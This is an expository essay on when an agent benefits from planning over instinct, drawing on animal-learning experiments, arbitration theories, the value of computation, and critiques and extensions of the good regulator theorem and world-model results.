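The agent is more likely to have an imperfect signal that identifies either kind of case correctly with probability *q*. If it plans when the signal indicates a familiar case and follows instinct otherwise, its success rate is

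0.5 × [0.9*q* + 0.7(1 − *q*)] + 0.5 × [0.7*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*)] = 0.55 + 0.25*q*

This is above 0.70 only if *q* is above 0.6, because planning helps only when the plan is more likely to succeed than instinct. When the signal indicates a familiar case, the plan succeeds with probability 0.9*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*), which reaches 0.7 at *q* = 0.6. A signal that is right 55% of the time contains some information, but an agent that acted on it would succeed 68.75% of the time, so it should ignore the signal and follow instinct.

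The model also uses time, memory and attention. If this reduces the success rate by *c*, the agent benefits only when *q* is above 0.6 + 4*c*. A reduction of two percentage points raises the threshold to 0.68, and with a reduction of ten points or more, even a perfect model gives no net benefit.

But a reliability model can reduce the amount of planning. Suppose making each plan lowers the agent's score by 0.04. With a perfect signal, an agent that always plans and then decides whether to use the plan would score 0.76. If it checks the signal first and plans only in familiar cases, it makes half as many plans and scores 0.78.

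The calculation assumes that the instinct works equally well in familiar and unfamiliar cases. That is reasonable if the unfamiliar cases are new to the animal but were common for its ancestors. An animal's first encounter with a snake is one example. A road full of cars, however, may be new to both the animal and its ancestors. Suppose the instinct succeeds 80% of the time in familiar cases and 60% in unfamiliar ones, which still averages 70%. A perfect self-model now raises the success rate to only 75%, and the signal has to be right more than two-thirds of the time to help. An agent in a very new world has less to gain from knowing that its plans are unreliable, because its instincts are often unreliable there too.

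A better planner needs a reliability model for a different reason. Suppose 80% of cases are familiar, the instinct succeeds 70% of the time in both familiar and unfamiliar cases, and the agent's plans succeed 80% of the time on average. The agent should then plan by default and use the model to recognise the few cases where instinct would do better. A perfect model would raise the success rate by only six percentage points, and an imperfect one would have to be right more than about 73% of the time to improve on always planning.

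### How animals might decide which system to use

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the brain gives control to whichever of two learned systems is less uncertain. One plans by searching a tree of possible actions and outcomes, and the other stores a single value for each action in each situation. Stored values are quick to use, but they don't record what the reward is, so they don't change immediately when the reward loses its appeal.

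Psychologists use this difference to tell habits from planned actions in rats. They train a hungry rat to press a lever and then go to a food tray. Next they make the food less attractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with illness. Then they let the rat press the lever again but deliver no food, so it can't learn anything new about the result. The rat should press less if it is planning and as much as before if it is acting from habit.

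After moderate training, rats press a lever less when the food it delivers loses its value, but after extensive training they keep pressing. Rats that have learned two actions for two different foods remain sensitive to the loss of value even after extensive training. Going to the food tray, which is closer to the reward than pressing the lever, also seems to remain sensitive, although Daw and colleagues describe the evidence for this as less persuasive.

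Their theory explains the pattern by giving each system a different source of error. Planning makes better use of a small amount of experience, but every search step adds some computational noise. Stored values avoid that noise but take longer to learn and become outdated if the task changes. Suppose the less uncertain system controls each action. The planner's estimate has an uncertainty of 0.01 from limited experience, plus 0.01 for each search step, and the stored value has an uncertainty of 0.025. The planner then controls an action one step from food, where its uncertainty is 0.02, and the stored value controls an action two steps away, where the planner's uncertainty is 0.03. With two actions and two foods, the rat has less experience of each, so the stored values stay more uncertain and the planner keeps control.

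Daw and colleagues reproduced the rats' behaviour in simulations. Brain damage can also impair one system without the other. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region associated with habits, stay sensitive to the food's value despite long training. Damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex removes this sensitivity even after moderate training. The simulations matched the general pattern but were not precise fits, so they support the idea of a trade-off more than the exact rule for resolving it.

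Only part of this theory applies to instincts. It makes sense to favour the less uncertain system whether its responses are learned or inherited, but an agent can't estimate the uncertainty of an instinct as it does for a habit. It judges a habit from its own experience, whereas an instinct comes from its ancestors' experience, which it has no record of. Either evolution would have to build in a level of confidence along with the instinct, or the agent would have to track how well the instinct works. A habit also gains control as the agent repeats an action, whereas an instinct is ready the first time and should lose control as the agent learns more about the consequences.

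A system can also be confident and wrong. The grid-world agent in the previous section kept predicting worms where it had already eaten them, and giving control to the more confident system would not have helped if the faulty model had made those predictions with high confidence.

Dorfman and Gershman's theory of Pavlovian and instrumental control applies more directly to inherited responses. The Pavlovian predictor learns one reward rate for each cue, while the instrumental predictor learns a separate rate for each action. The instrumental predictor therefore has more to learn and can fit chance patterns in the data, so the brain should rely on it only if the data justify the extra complexity.

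For example, suppose an animal sees a cue 20 times, acting on ten occasions and holding back on ten. It initially considers the two predictors equally plausible, and each predictor starts by treating every possible reward rate as equally likely. If acting and holding back each bring five rewards, the data are about twice as probable under the Pavlovian predictor, so the animal would give that predictor a weight of about 66%. If acting brings eight rewards and holding back brings only two, the data are about 16 times as probable under the instrumental predictor, and the Pavlovian predictor would get a weight of about 6%.

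To test the theory, Dorfman and Gershman had people learn when to press a key for money. Pressing brought a reward 75% of the time for one coloured shape, and holding back did so equally often for another. For a third shape, pressing brought a reward 50% of the time in the low-control condition and 80% in the high-control condition. They measured Pavlovian bias as how much better people did when pressing was correct than when holding back was correct.

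In both experiments, which included 185 and 129 people after exclusions, the bias was larger in the low-control condition, but the differences were small (0.31 and 0.18 standard deviations). The bias faded with practice, as the theory predicts. The researchers excluded about 30% of participants for inaccuracy, including anyone who was right less than 30% of the time for any one condition. That rule would exclude someone who nearly always pressed when they should have held back, so the analysis may leave out people with the strongest bias.

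A competing explanation could account for some of the effect. Dorfman and Gershman cite work by Swart and colleagues in which people learned faster from rewards for acting than from rewards for holding back. This would make people press more even if the instrumental system were in control, and Dorfman and Gershman's model doesn't include it. Still, *Adolescents flexibly adapt action selection based on controllability inferences* lists several other studies, in adult humans and animals, that also found stronger Pavlovian responses in uncontrollable environments than in controllable ones.

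Having little control over an outcome is only a weak reason to trust an instinct. If nothing the agent does affects the outcome, following instinct does little harm, but the same is true of most other responses. The agent may also wrongly conclude that it has no control. In learned helplessness, animals that have experienced inescapable shocks may later fail to learn to escape when they can, and once they stop trying, they get less evidence that trying would work.

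### When more thinking is worthwhile

Neither theory of arbitration, in its basic form, accounts for the time an agent spends deciding. Kool et al. (2018) note that planning inevitably uses more time and resources than looking up a stored value. A plan can therefore be more accurate than an instinct and still not be worth making.

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed a general rule for this. An agent should think further only if the expected improvement in its choice is greater than the cost of thinking. The value of a computation is

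value of computation = expected value of the action chosen after thinking − expected value of the current best action − cost of thinking

Here the agent judges both actions by what it expects to know after thinking. *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999) summarises two cases in which thinking is pointless: when the delay outweighs the improvement, and when thinking can't change what the agent does.

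The mouse can use this rule when it hears a rustle. Suppose again that one rustle in fifty is a weasel. If it runs at once, it loses one meal. If it listens for another second and can then tell exactly what made the noise, it will run only from weasels, which reduces the average loss from false alarms and necessary escapes to 0.02 meals. But if there is a weasel, it may strike during that second. Let *s* be the chance that it does. The expected loss from listening is then

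0.02 + 19.98*s*

meals, which is less than one only if *s* is below about 5%. A mouse a long way from the grass might reasonably listen, while one right beside it should run.

When the chance of a weasel is one in 5,000, the mouse would stay where it is even if it didn't listen, so listening adds no danger. But listening can gain it at most about a fifth of a meal, so if it would miss more food than that by listening, it should keep eating. The value of further thought therefore depends on what the agent would otherwise do, as well as on how uncertain it is.

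An agent can also stop planning partway. Daw and colleagues point out that a planner could search a few steps ahead and use stored values for whatever lies beyond, continuing the search only while the extra accuracy is worth the effort. Inherited preferences could serve as those stored values, much like the scoring of positions in Deep Blue.

Russell and Wefald's rule is hard to apply because working out the value of thinking also takes thinking. An agent that tried to calculate that value exactly could easily spend longer on it than on the original decision. It can instead use a simple reliability model, such as a rough estimate of how often further thought has led it to a better choice in similar cases. Where even a rough estimate takes too long, evolution or a designer can build in the decision to stop thinking.

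### When arbitration fails

Animals sometimes follow an instinct even when they have learned a better response and have plenty of time to use it. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms*, Breland and Breland (1961) described several examples from their business, which trained animals for shows and advertisements. They had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, mostly by rewarding them with food.

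One of these animals was a raccoon that had to put coins in a metal box. It learned to pick up a single coin, but it was reluctant to let go and kept rubbing it against the inside of the box. When it had to deposit two coins for each reward, it spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them in and out of the box. This got worse over time even though it brought no food, and the Brelands had to give up on the display.

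Pigs did well at a similar task for weeks or months, but then began dropping the wooden coins on the way to the bank, pushing them along the ground with their snouts and tossing them in the air. Eventually a pig needed about ten minutes to carry four coins roughly six feet, and it no longer earned enough food in a day. Making the pigs hungrier did not stop this. Breland and Breland called the pattern "instinctive drift" because the animals drifted from what they had learned towards the ways their species naturally handle food.

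The theories above have difficulty explaining these cases. The food depended entirely on what the animal did with the coins, so Dorfman and Gershman's theory predicts that the learned response would gain control with practice. In the pigs, it lost control instead. This may be because practice also strengthened the association between coins and food, until the pigs rooted at the coins as they would for food.

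The Brelands' report is a set of trainers' observations without control groups, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Most chickens managed a task that required pecking plastic capsules off a slide, but about 20% dragged the capsules into the cage and pounded them on the floor instead. Another group learned to swing a toy baseball bat from inside a cage. When the trainers took the cage away, the chickens chased the ball all over the field, although they had never had access to it before. Their apparent learning had depended partly on the cage, which kept them from following their instincts.

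Experiments with pigeons provide more controlled evidence. According to the review *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, Brown and Jenkins lit up a small disc shortly before giving pigeons grain. The birds didn't have to do anything to get the grain, but 68 of 70 pecked the disc at least once in 160 trials. In 1969, Williams and Williams changed the procedure so that any peck turned off the light and cancelled the food. Most of their pigeons kept pecking, though less often, and lost a significant amount of food.

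The reward of turning off the light can't be the whole explanation for the pigeons' pecking. In *The Role Of Positive Conditioned Reinforcement In The Maintenance Of Keypecking*, Schwartz left the light on after a peck but still cancelled the food, and the pigeons pecked on 50–66% of trials. Pigeons also don't peck at every light that signals something important. In *Maintenance Of Keypecking In Pigeons By A Food Avoidance* (1973), one colour of light came before food and another before an electric shock, and a peck would prevent either. The pigeons pecked at the food light and lost the food, but they didn't peck at the shock light to avoid the shock. This suggests that the pecking is a feeding response.

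The pigeons could still learn from the consequences of some of their pecks. Schwartz and Williams (1972) found in *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon* that rewards affected how often pigeons made long pecks but not how often they made short ones. They proposed that short pecks come from the normal feeding pattern. If so, pecking can be controlled in two ways, and a pigeon may have learned that pecking is a mistake without being able to stop every peck.

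Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014) note in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* that a later study by Sanabria and colleagues found much less of this persistent pecking. They suggest that pigeons may differ in how strongly a cue for food attracts them. Their model adds a planner's values to those from a system that learns how attractive each object is, with a fixed weight for each bird.

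A simplified version shows why a pigeon might keep pecking even though its planner knows better. Let *w* be the weight on the attraction of the light, and let the strength of that attraction, *v*, be the proportion of recent trials in which food followed the light. The planner gives holding back a value of 0 and pecking a value of −1, because a peck loses the food. The pigeon pecks when

*wv* − (1 − *w*) > 0

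or when *v* is above (1 − *w*)/*w*. If *w* is 0.6, it pecks whenever food has followed the light on more than two-thirds of trials. Pecking cancels food and weakens the attraction, so the pigeon stops, the food returns, and the attraction builds up again. In the long run it pecks on about a third of trials. A pigeon with a *w* of 0.5 or less never pecks at all.

Lesaint and colleagues set the values in their full model by hand to match the general results, so individual differences are a plausible but unproven explanation. Still, the planner in the model already has the right answer, so better planning wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. The weight would have to change, as it does in Dorfman and Gershman's theory, but Dorfman and Gershman leave the pigeons' behaviour for future versions of their model to explain. Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006) also found that Pavlovian responses could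 seriously interfere with learned behaviour in simulations of a similar task and of a maze.

Pigeons that couldn't stop pecking would peck a second lit key instead if doing so didn't cancel the food. The experimenters provided the second key, so the birds didn't plan this solution. But an agent that could predict its own urges might arrange something similar for itself and get the food without overcoming the instinct.

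## What the good regulator theorem proves

An agent that could predict its own urges would have a model of itself. People often cite the good regulator theorem as a reason to think that successful agents need models, although it concerns models of whatever the agent controls. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, presented it as proof that good regulation requires a model. They concluded that someone designing air traffic control could start by building a model without worrying about wasting time, and that neurologists could be sure the brain models its environment. The theorem is correct, but it supports neither conclusion.

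### The set-up

The theorem has three variables:

- *S* is the state of the system, such as the positions of the aircraft around an airport.
- *R* is the regulator's response.
- *Z* is the outcome, which depends only on *S* and *R*.

Each state has a fixed probability. The regulator sees the state and responds according to a rule, which may involve chance. In one of Conant and Ashby's examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. *S* includes the bird's flight, *R* is what happens in the hunter's brain, and *Z* is whether the shot hits.

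The regulator senses the cause of a disturbance instead of waiting for its effect. Conant and Ashby illustrate this with a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. The cow's skin senses the cold, and its body produces more heat before its blood has cooled. A regulator that reacted only to cooler blood would always let the temperature drop a little first.

A regulator succeeds, in their sense, if it makes the entropy of *Z* as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are:

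*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*)

The sum runs over all outcomes. The entropy is 0 if one outcome is certain, 1 bit if two outcomes are equally likely, and about 0.47 bits if their probabilities are split 90:10. Conant and Ashby chose entropy partly because it works for outcomes that people can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawler's net.

### The proof

The main step is a lemma: an optimal regulator never answers the same state with responses that lead to different outcomes.

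Suppose that it did. In some state it sometimes gives response *a*, which leads to outcome *x*, and sometimes *b*, which leads to *y*. Let *x* be at least as probable overall as *y* (if it isn't, swap the names). Now change the regulator so that it gives *a* slightly more often in that state and *b* slightly less. Once this has moved a probability of Δ from *y* to *x*, the entropy is changing at the rate

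log₂ [(*p*(*y*) − Δ) / (*p*(*x*) + Δ)]

This is negative, because *x* is now more probable than *y*. The change therefore lowers the entropy, so the original regulator wasn't optimal. For example, moving from a 50:50 split to 60:40 reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0.97.

An optimal regulator may still choose at random between responses that lead to the same outcome. If it instead always gave the same one of those responses in each state, the outcomes wouldn't change, so it would remain optimal. Conant and Ashby call this kind of regulator the simplest, and describe any optimal regulator that randomises as "unnecessarily complex". Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator is a deterministic map from *S* to *R*.

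### A worked example

Here is a system with three equally likely states. The table gives the outcome of each response.

| State | Response *a* | Response *b* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x* | *y* |
| 2 | *y* | *x* |
| 3 | *x* | *x* |

A regulator that gives *a* in state 1 and *b* in state 2 always gets *x*, whatever it does in state 3, so the entropy of the outcome is 0. If it tossed a coin to choose between *a* and *b* in state 1, it would get *y* one time in six, and the entropy would be 0.65 bits. If it gave *a* in every state, it would get *y* a third of the time, and the entropy would be 0.92 bits.

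Tossing a coin in state 3 is harmless but unnecessary, because both responses lead to *x*. Removing the coin leaves two simplest optimal regulators, one that gives *a* in state 3 and one that gives *b*.

The first of these responds with *a* to both state 1 and state 3, so it needs only a sensor that detects whether the system is in state 2. Someone who saw the regulator give *a* couldn't tell whether the system was in state 1 or state 3.

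If *a* instead leads to *x* in every state, a regulator that always gives *a* is optimal and needs no sensor. But a constant function is still a function of the state, so by Conant and Ashby's definition this regulator is a "model" of the system.

The same is true of a mouse that never leaves its burrow. It makes the same response whatever the weasels outside are doing, and it always starves. Its rule minimises the entropy of the outcome but contains no information about weasels.

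### What the critics object to

The title of Conant and Ashby's paper refers to every good regulator, but the theorem covers only the simplest optimal ones, as they acknowledge in their comments on the proof. John Wentworth (2021) writes in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that theirs may be "the most misleading title and summary" he has seen on a mathematics paper. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism and credits earlier blog posts by Wentworth and the mathematician John Baez.

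Conant and Ashby also claim in the paper's summary that the regulator must be isomorphic with the system. An isomorphism normally matches two things one to one and preserves their structure, but the regulator in the table merges two states. They discuss many possible definitions of a model, and remark that adjusting the definitions could seemingly make almost any claim true, including their title. They settle on a definition that requires only that the regulator's behaviour be a function of the system's.

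Some researchers still accept the strong reading. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) grants that effective regulation requires an internal model and disputes only whether having one makes a system conscious.

Low entropy is a poor measure of success in the ordinary sense, as the starving mouse shows. Alfred Harwood's *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) repeats an earlier guide's example of a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F. Harwood treats low entropy as usually necessary for a useful regulator, but not sufficient. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) replaces entropy with the length of the shortest program that could reproduce the record of outcomes. A regulator is good if the record would need a longer program without it. This measure can be applied to a single run, but it has the same flaw as entropy, because a very short program can also reproduce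 the record of a room that stays at 350°F.

The most serious objection is that a map from states to responses need not reconstruct the system. Conant and Ashby's proof assumes that the regulator already knows the state. Wentworth points out that a regulator copying its input to its output would count as a model, however complicated the system was. The theorem restricts only what an optimal regulator does. A mouse that runs from every rustle by instinct also has a definite response to each sound, so the theorem can't be used to distinguish it from a mouse that plans.

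It is also unclear how many real controllers the theorem covers. In the comments on Harwood's explanation, Richard Kennaway objects that a thermostat measures room temperature, which is the outcome *Z*, and never observes the weather or the open window that disturbs it. He concludes that the theorem excludes every control system that senses what it controls. Harwood replies that one can divide time into steps and apply the theorem to each. Kennaway answers that this leaves out the feedback, because each outcome affects the next response.

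Another commenter gives the example of a robot that estimates its position only from how far its wheels have turned. Kennaway counters that this robot controls only its estimate, which may drift from its real position. Conant and Ashby claimed that their theorem also applies to feedback, but they admitted that feedback alone can't bring the entropy to zero. Even if the theorem did apply to feedback, it would imply only that the thermostat shouldn't randomise.

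### Repairing the theorem

Wentworth proposes several changes, the first of which is to give the regulator an observation *X* instead of the state *S* itself. If *X* contains enough information to work out *S* exactly, Conant and Ashby's proof still holds, and the simplest optimal regulator responds only to *S*, ignoring any other details of *X*. This is a better reason to talk about a model, because the regulator behaves as though it had worked out *S* from *X*.

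Next, he lets the observation be incomplete and replaces low entropy with expected utility, the average value of the outcome. After observing *X*, the regulator should choose the response *r* that maximises

Σ *P*(*s* | *X*) *u*(*s*, *r*)

where the sum runs over the possible states, *P*(*s* | *X*) is the probability of state *s* given the observation, and *u*(*s*, *r*) is the expected utility of giving response *r* in that state. The observation affects this sum only through the probabilities. If two observations give every state the same probability, they pose exactly the same problem, and a regulator without unnecessary variation gives the same response to both. It therefore behaves as though it had calculated the probabilities and then forgotten the observation.

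This version still describes only behaviour. Suppose a rustle and a smell each mean a one in fifty chance of a weasel. A mouse that runs from both fits the result perfectly, but it may have inherited two separate reflexes and never estimated a probability.

Wentworth was unsure whether the result would hold for entropy, because minimizing entropy can make the best response to one observation depend on the responses to others. Suppose a regulator always gets *x* after one observation and always gets *y* after another. The outcome has an entropy of 0 after each observation, but if the two observations are equally likely, the overall entropy of the outcome is 1 bit.

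*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2025) proves that the result does hold. Suppose that after some observation the regulator chooses between two responses at random. Its overall distribution of outcomes is then a mixture of the two distributions it would get by always choosing one response or always choosing the other. The entropy of a mixture is at least the weighted average of the entropies of its parts, and it is greater unless the parts are identical. So at least one of the fixed choices does as well as randomising, and better unless both responses lead to the same distribution. The same reasoning applies to a regulator that responds differently to two observations that give the same probabilities.

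Harwood's proof also allows chance to affect the outcome directly, and it doesn't need Conant and Ashby's assumption that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes. He emphasises that his theorem, like theirs, implies nothing about what is inside the regulator except that it must be compatible with the regulator's behaviour.

### When an agent has to remember a model

Wentworth's last version does place a requirement on the inside of the regulator. The regulator observes *X* and stores something about it in a memory, *M*. Later it receives more information, *Y*, which determines its goal. It must then choose a response using only *M* and *Y*.

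For example, a mouse passes a patch of grass in the morning and notices either old weasel droppings or a fresh scent. In the evening it finds out how much food is there and decides whether to go. The chance of a weasel is one in 500 if the mouse saw droppings and one in 250 if it noticed the scent. A weasel would kill the mouse, and its life is again worth a thousand meals. If it goes, it therefore loses two meals on average in the first case and four in the second.

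If the patch turns out to hold three meals, the mouse should go in the first case and stay home in the second. Its memory has to distinguish droppings from scent because it doesn't know in the morning how much food there will be. But suppose a footprint means the same one in 500 chance as droppings. The mouse can then forget which of the two it saw, since both would lead it to the same choice, whatever the amount of food.

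The general proof has the same two parts. If two observations give the same probabilities for the system's states, the same response is best for both, whatever *Y* turns out to be, so the smallest sufficient memory stores them identically. If they give different probabilities, and the best responses differ for some possible *Y*, the memory must store them differently. The contents of the memory then correspond one to one with the probabilities. The memory can use any code, so someone who inspected it might not recognise a probability.

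For this conclusion to hold, the regulator must choose optimally, receive information at different times, and store as little as possible. Every difference in the probabilities must also matter for some goal it might later have.

The conclusion depends heavily on the last two conditions. A mouse with enough memory could remember the signs themselves and work out the danger in the evening, without storing an estimate of it during the day. If the patch always held exactly one meal, the mouse should stay at home after any of the three signs, so it wouldn't have to distinguish them. An instinct to avoid every trace of weasels would work just as well. An agent has more reason to keep a detailed world model if it can't tell in advance what it will need to decide.

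*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* argues that these theorems are easy consequences of a known result about the least information needed to describe a probability distribution. The post adds that an agent with a single fixed aim needs to know only how well each policy serves that aim, which it can learn by trial and error without predicting the individual consequences. Wentworth replied that he agreed entirely about the original theorem and to some extent about his own version.

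### Beliefs that an observer ascribes

Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that covers every successful regulator, including thermostats, by changing what it means to have a model. In their definition, the model is part of how an observer interprets the regulator.

In the theorem, an agent and its environment are two machines that affect each other. At each step, the agent takes an action that depends on its internal state, the environment changes, and the agent's sensor reading changes its internal state. An observer chooses a good set, the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty group of combinations that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

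Suppose a thermostat has two states, on and off. At each step, the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The thermostat then switches on if it reads 19°C or less, switches off if it reads 21°C or more, and otherwise stays as it is. If it starts on at 19°C, the pair repeats this cycle forever:

on at 19 → on at 20 → off at 21 → off at 20 → on at 19

These four combinations lie between 19°C and 21°C, so the thermostat is a good regulator for that range. An observer can ascribe beliefs to it by listing the temperatures that go with each of its states. The ascribed belief is that the room is at 19 or 20°C when the thermostat is on, and at 20 or 21°C when it is off.

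These beliefs also change as they should. An observer who knows the heater is on and the room is at 19 or 20 degrees can predict 20 or 21 for the next step. If the sensor then reads 21, only 21 remains possible. The thermostat switches off, and its new belief of "20 or 21" includes the correct temperature. This belief is less precise than the reading allows, but Virgo and colleagues permit an agent to forget. They rule out only beliefs that exclude something still possible.

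They prove that this works for every good regulator, and that the converse holds. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions. If the pair never leaves the chosen combinations, the ascribed beliefs never exclude the true state. If those combinations are all in the good set, the agent always "believes" that its goal is met.

However, the beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so it has one unchanging belief, roughly that the door is somewhere in the range where doorstops work. A detective's beliefs change with each clue. Virgo and colleagues think that many interesting systems lie between these extremes, and they reject Conant and Ashby's advice to begin every design with a model. They don't yet have a measure of how trivial a model is. Without one, we can't conclude from an agent's success that it knows much about the world.

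The observer chooses, among other things, where the agent ends and what it is trying to do. Even when the good set consists of states of the agent, such as a healthy range of body temperatures, the ascribed model is still a model of the environment. The theorem also assumes that nothing happens by chance, and Virgo and colleagues say it isn't obvious how to extend it to systems that involve chance.

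### The internal model principle

The internal model principle, a related result in control engineering that Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham developed in the mid-1970s, requires something more specific inside the controller. If a controller completely removes an error despite a continuing disturbance, then under certain assumptions it must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

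A car's cruise control shows why. Suppose that holding a set speed on a long, even slope takes 10 extra units of power. A controller that adds 5 units for each km/h of lost speed settles 2 km/h below the set speed. It can't reach the set speed, because with no error it would add no power. A second controller keeps a running total of the error and uses that total to set the power. The total stops changing only when the error is zero, and by then it supplies the 10 units. This controller can therefore produce a constant signal, matching the constant slope, without any error. If the road rose and fell in a regular wave, the controller would need a part that oscillated at the same frequency to hold the set speed.

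*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* sketches a proof for linear systems that have to follow a target signal. Engineers can write such a signal as a ratio of polynomials, *a*/*b*, where *b* determines how the signal behaves over time. If *n*/*d* describes the controller and the machine together, the error is

*ad* / [*b*(*d* + *n*)]

For the error to disappear, *d* must contain, and so cancel, every factor of *b* that represents a pattern that doesn't die away on its own. Any of those factors that aren't already in the machine must be in the controller.

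This kind of model can be very small. In another comment on Harwood's explanation, Kennaway argued that precise temperature control needs only a PID controller, a standard design with no apparent model. But the "I" stands for "integral", a running total of the error, and under the internal model principle that total is a model of a constant disturbance. Part of the disagreement is therefore about the word "model". The running total lets the controller compensate for a slope, but a planner couldn't use it as a world model because it doesn't predict the results of different actions.

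Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, examine how the engineers' models relate to the ones cognitive scientists discuss. They show that if a controller in a system without outside input has an internal model in the engineering sense, an observer can also interpret the controller as updating beliefs. Virgo and colleagues note that this earlier result requires the controller to fully observe what it controls, which animals and robots usually can't do.

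### Agents that can pursue many goals

The strongest recent result concerns agents that can pursue many different goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) reject Conant and Ashby's standard because a policy that always takes the same action would meet it. They ask instead whether someone could work out how the environment behaves only from the actions an agent chooses for different goals.

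The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. Each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of steps to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth, *n*, is the number of steps in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

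Suppose a robot's push opens a certain door 30% of the time, and an investigator wants to find this figure without watching the door. The investigator gives the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can turn left and then get at most *k* openings in 100 pushes, or turn right and then get more than *k* openings in 100 pushes. A robot that always makes the best choice turns right when *k* is 29 or less and left when *k* is 30 or more, so the investigator can infer the probability from the value of *k* at which the robot switches.

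Richens and colleagues prove that someone can estimate every transition probability in this way. If the true probability is *P*, the error is at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a perfect agent and a probability of one half, the error is at most 0.1 at depth 51 and 0.01 at depth 5,001. If the agent succeeds half as often as the best possible agent, it needs about twice the depth to guarantee the same accuracy.

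The bound is much less useful for rare events. If one rustle in 5,000 is a weasel, the possible error at depth 101 is about 0.002, ten times the probability of a weasel. Agents can therefore do well at many goals while knowing little about rare dangers, even though knowledge of such dangers is among the things natural selection most favors building in.

Richens and colleagues also show that agents concerned only with the immediate result of one action don't need a world model. An agent that picks the better of two actions makes the same choice whether their success rates are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%.

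They tested a version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. At every depth tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank with depth at about the rate in the formula. This suggests that good average performance may be enough, at least in small environments.

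Richens and colleagues' theorem shows that the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment, but as they say, it doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. A huge table with the right action for every goal and situation would meet the theorem's conditions without predicting anything. The result is still much stronger than Conant and Ashby's, because a constant response could not meet those conditions.

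An agent needs more knowledge to adapt to changes in its environment than to pursue new goals in an unchanged one. Richens and Everitt had shown earlier that an agent able to adapt to enough such changes must have learned what causes what. Suppose the crickets fall silent whenever an owl is near. A mouse can use the silence to predict the owl without knowing which causes the other. Knowing this becomes important if something else, such as cold weather, starts to silence the crickets.

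*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and agents that can't see the whole state. The extension requires the agent's chance of success to be more than half the best possible, because an agent could reach half by tossing a coin between the two options, and its choices would then reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that, for deterministic agents that see the whole state, goals with two alternatives are enough, and that the error then shrinks faster with depth.

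Oddly, the extension to hidden states implies that the agent's choices reveal how the environment works even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing it has. After the first choice, moving at random is as good as any other strategy because the agent has unlimited time. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if slow success counted for less. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, the agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying environment. How much its choices would then reveal is an open problem.

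## Whether the theorem shows that agents need self-models

The results so far concern an agent's model of whatever it acts on. It is tempting to extend them to the agent itself:

1. A good regulator of a system must be a model of that system.
2. The system that an organism has to regulate includes the organism.
3. So a good organism must model itself.

The mathematician John Baez gave a tentative version of this argument in January 2016, in the post "The Internal Model Principle" on his blog Azimuth. A commenter on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* also quotes him as writing that he "got stuck" in Conant and Ashby's paper and could only guess at its core. Conant and Ashby don't make the argument themselves, since their corollary is about the brain's model of its environment.

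### What counts as a model of oneself

The first premise is true of the simplest optimal regulators if a "model" is any rule that gives one response to each state of the system. Self-models in that sense are very common. Sweating counts as a model of the body because a person sweats a definite amount at each blood temperature, and more when their blood is warmer. Fur that stays equally thick at every body temperature also counts, although it contains no information about how warm the animal is. Sweating does use such information, so it is a very simple self-model even in a stricter sense.

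With this definition, the argument can't show that an organism predicts what its body will do, let alone what it will choose. Researchers still cite these results for strong conclusions. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* mentions a 2020 advice paper for new robotics students that cites both the good regulator theorem and the internal model principle as showing that learning an optimal policy entails learning a model.

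The theorem also covers only optimal regulators, so it doesn't show how much an agent loses by having no self-model. Suppose a mouse does best at a distant patch of seeds unless it is tired, which it is one day in ten. On those days it would get half a meal more from a nearby patch. A mouse that ignores its tiredness loses a twentieth of a meal per day on average. It isn't optimal, but if keeping track of tiredness uses up a tenth of a meal per day, it does better than a mouse that keeps track.

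### Which part of the organism the theorem covers

The second premise is true of an organism's body, but the theorem applies only to a regulator that is separate from the system it regulates. Conant and Ashby define *S* as the events in "the rest of the system". In their example of the hunter, the regulator is the hunter's brain, so *S* excludes it. They list the hunter's posture among the disturbances, along with the wind and the light. The theorem can therefore apply to the hunter's brain as a regulator of the hunter's body, but not as a regulator of itself.

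Adding the regulator's response to *S* wouldn't help. The response would then be a function of the state for every regulator, good or bad, because the state would include the response. The proof would also fail, because it changes how often the regulator gives each response in a state while keeping the probabilities of the states fixed. If the state includes the response, changing how often the regulator gives each response also changes those probabilities.

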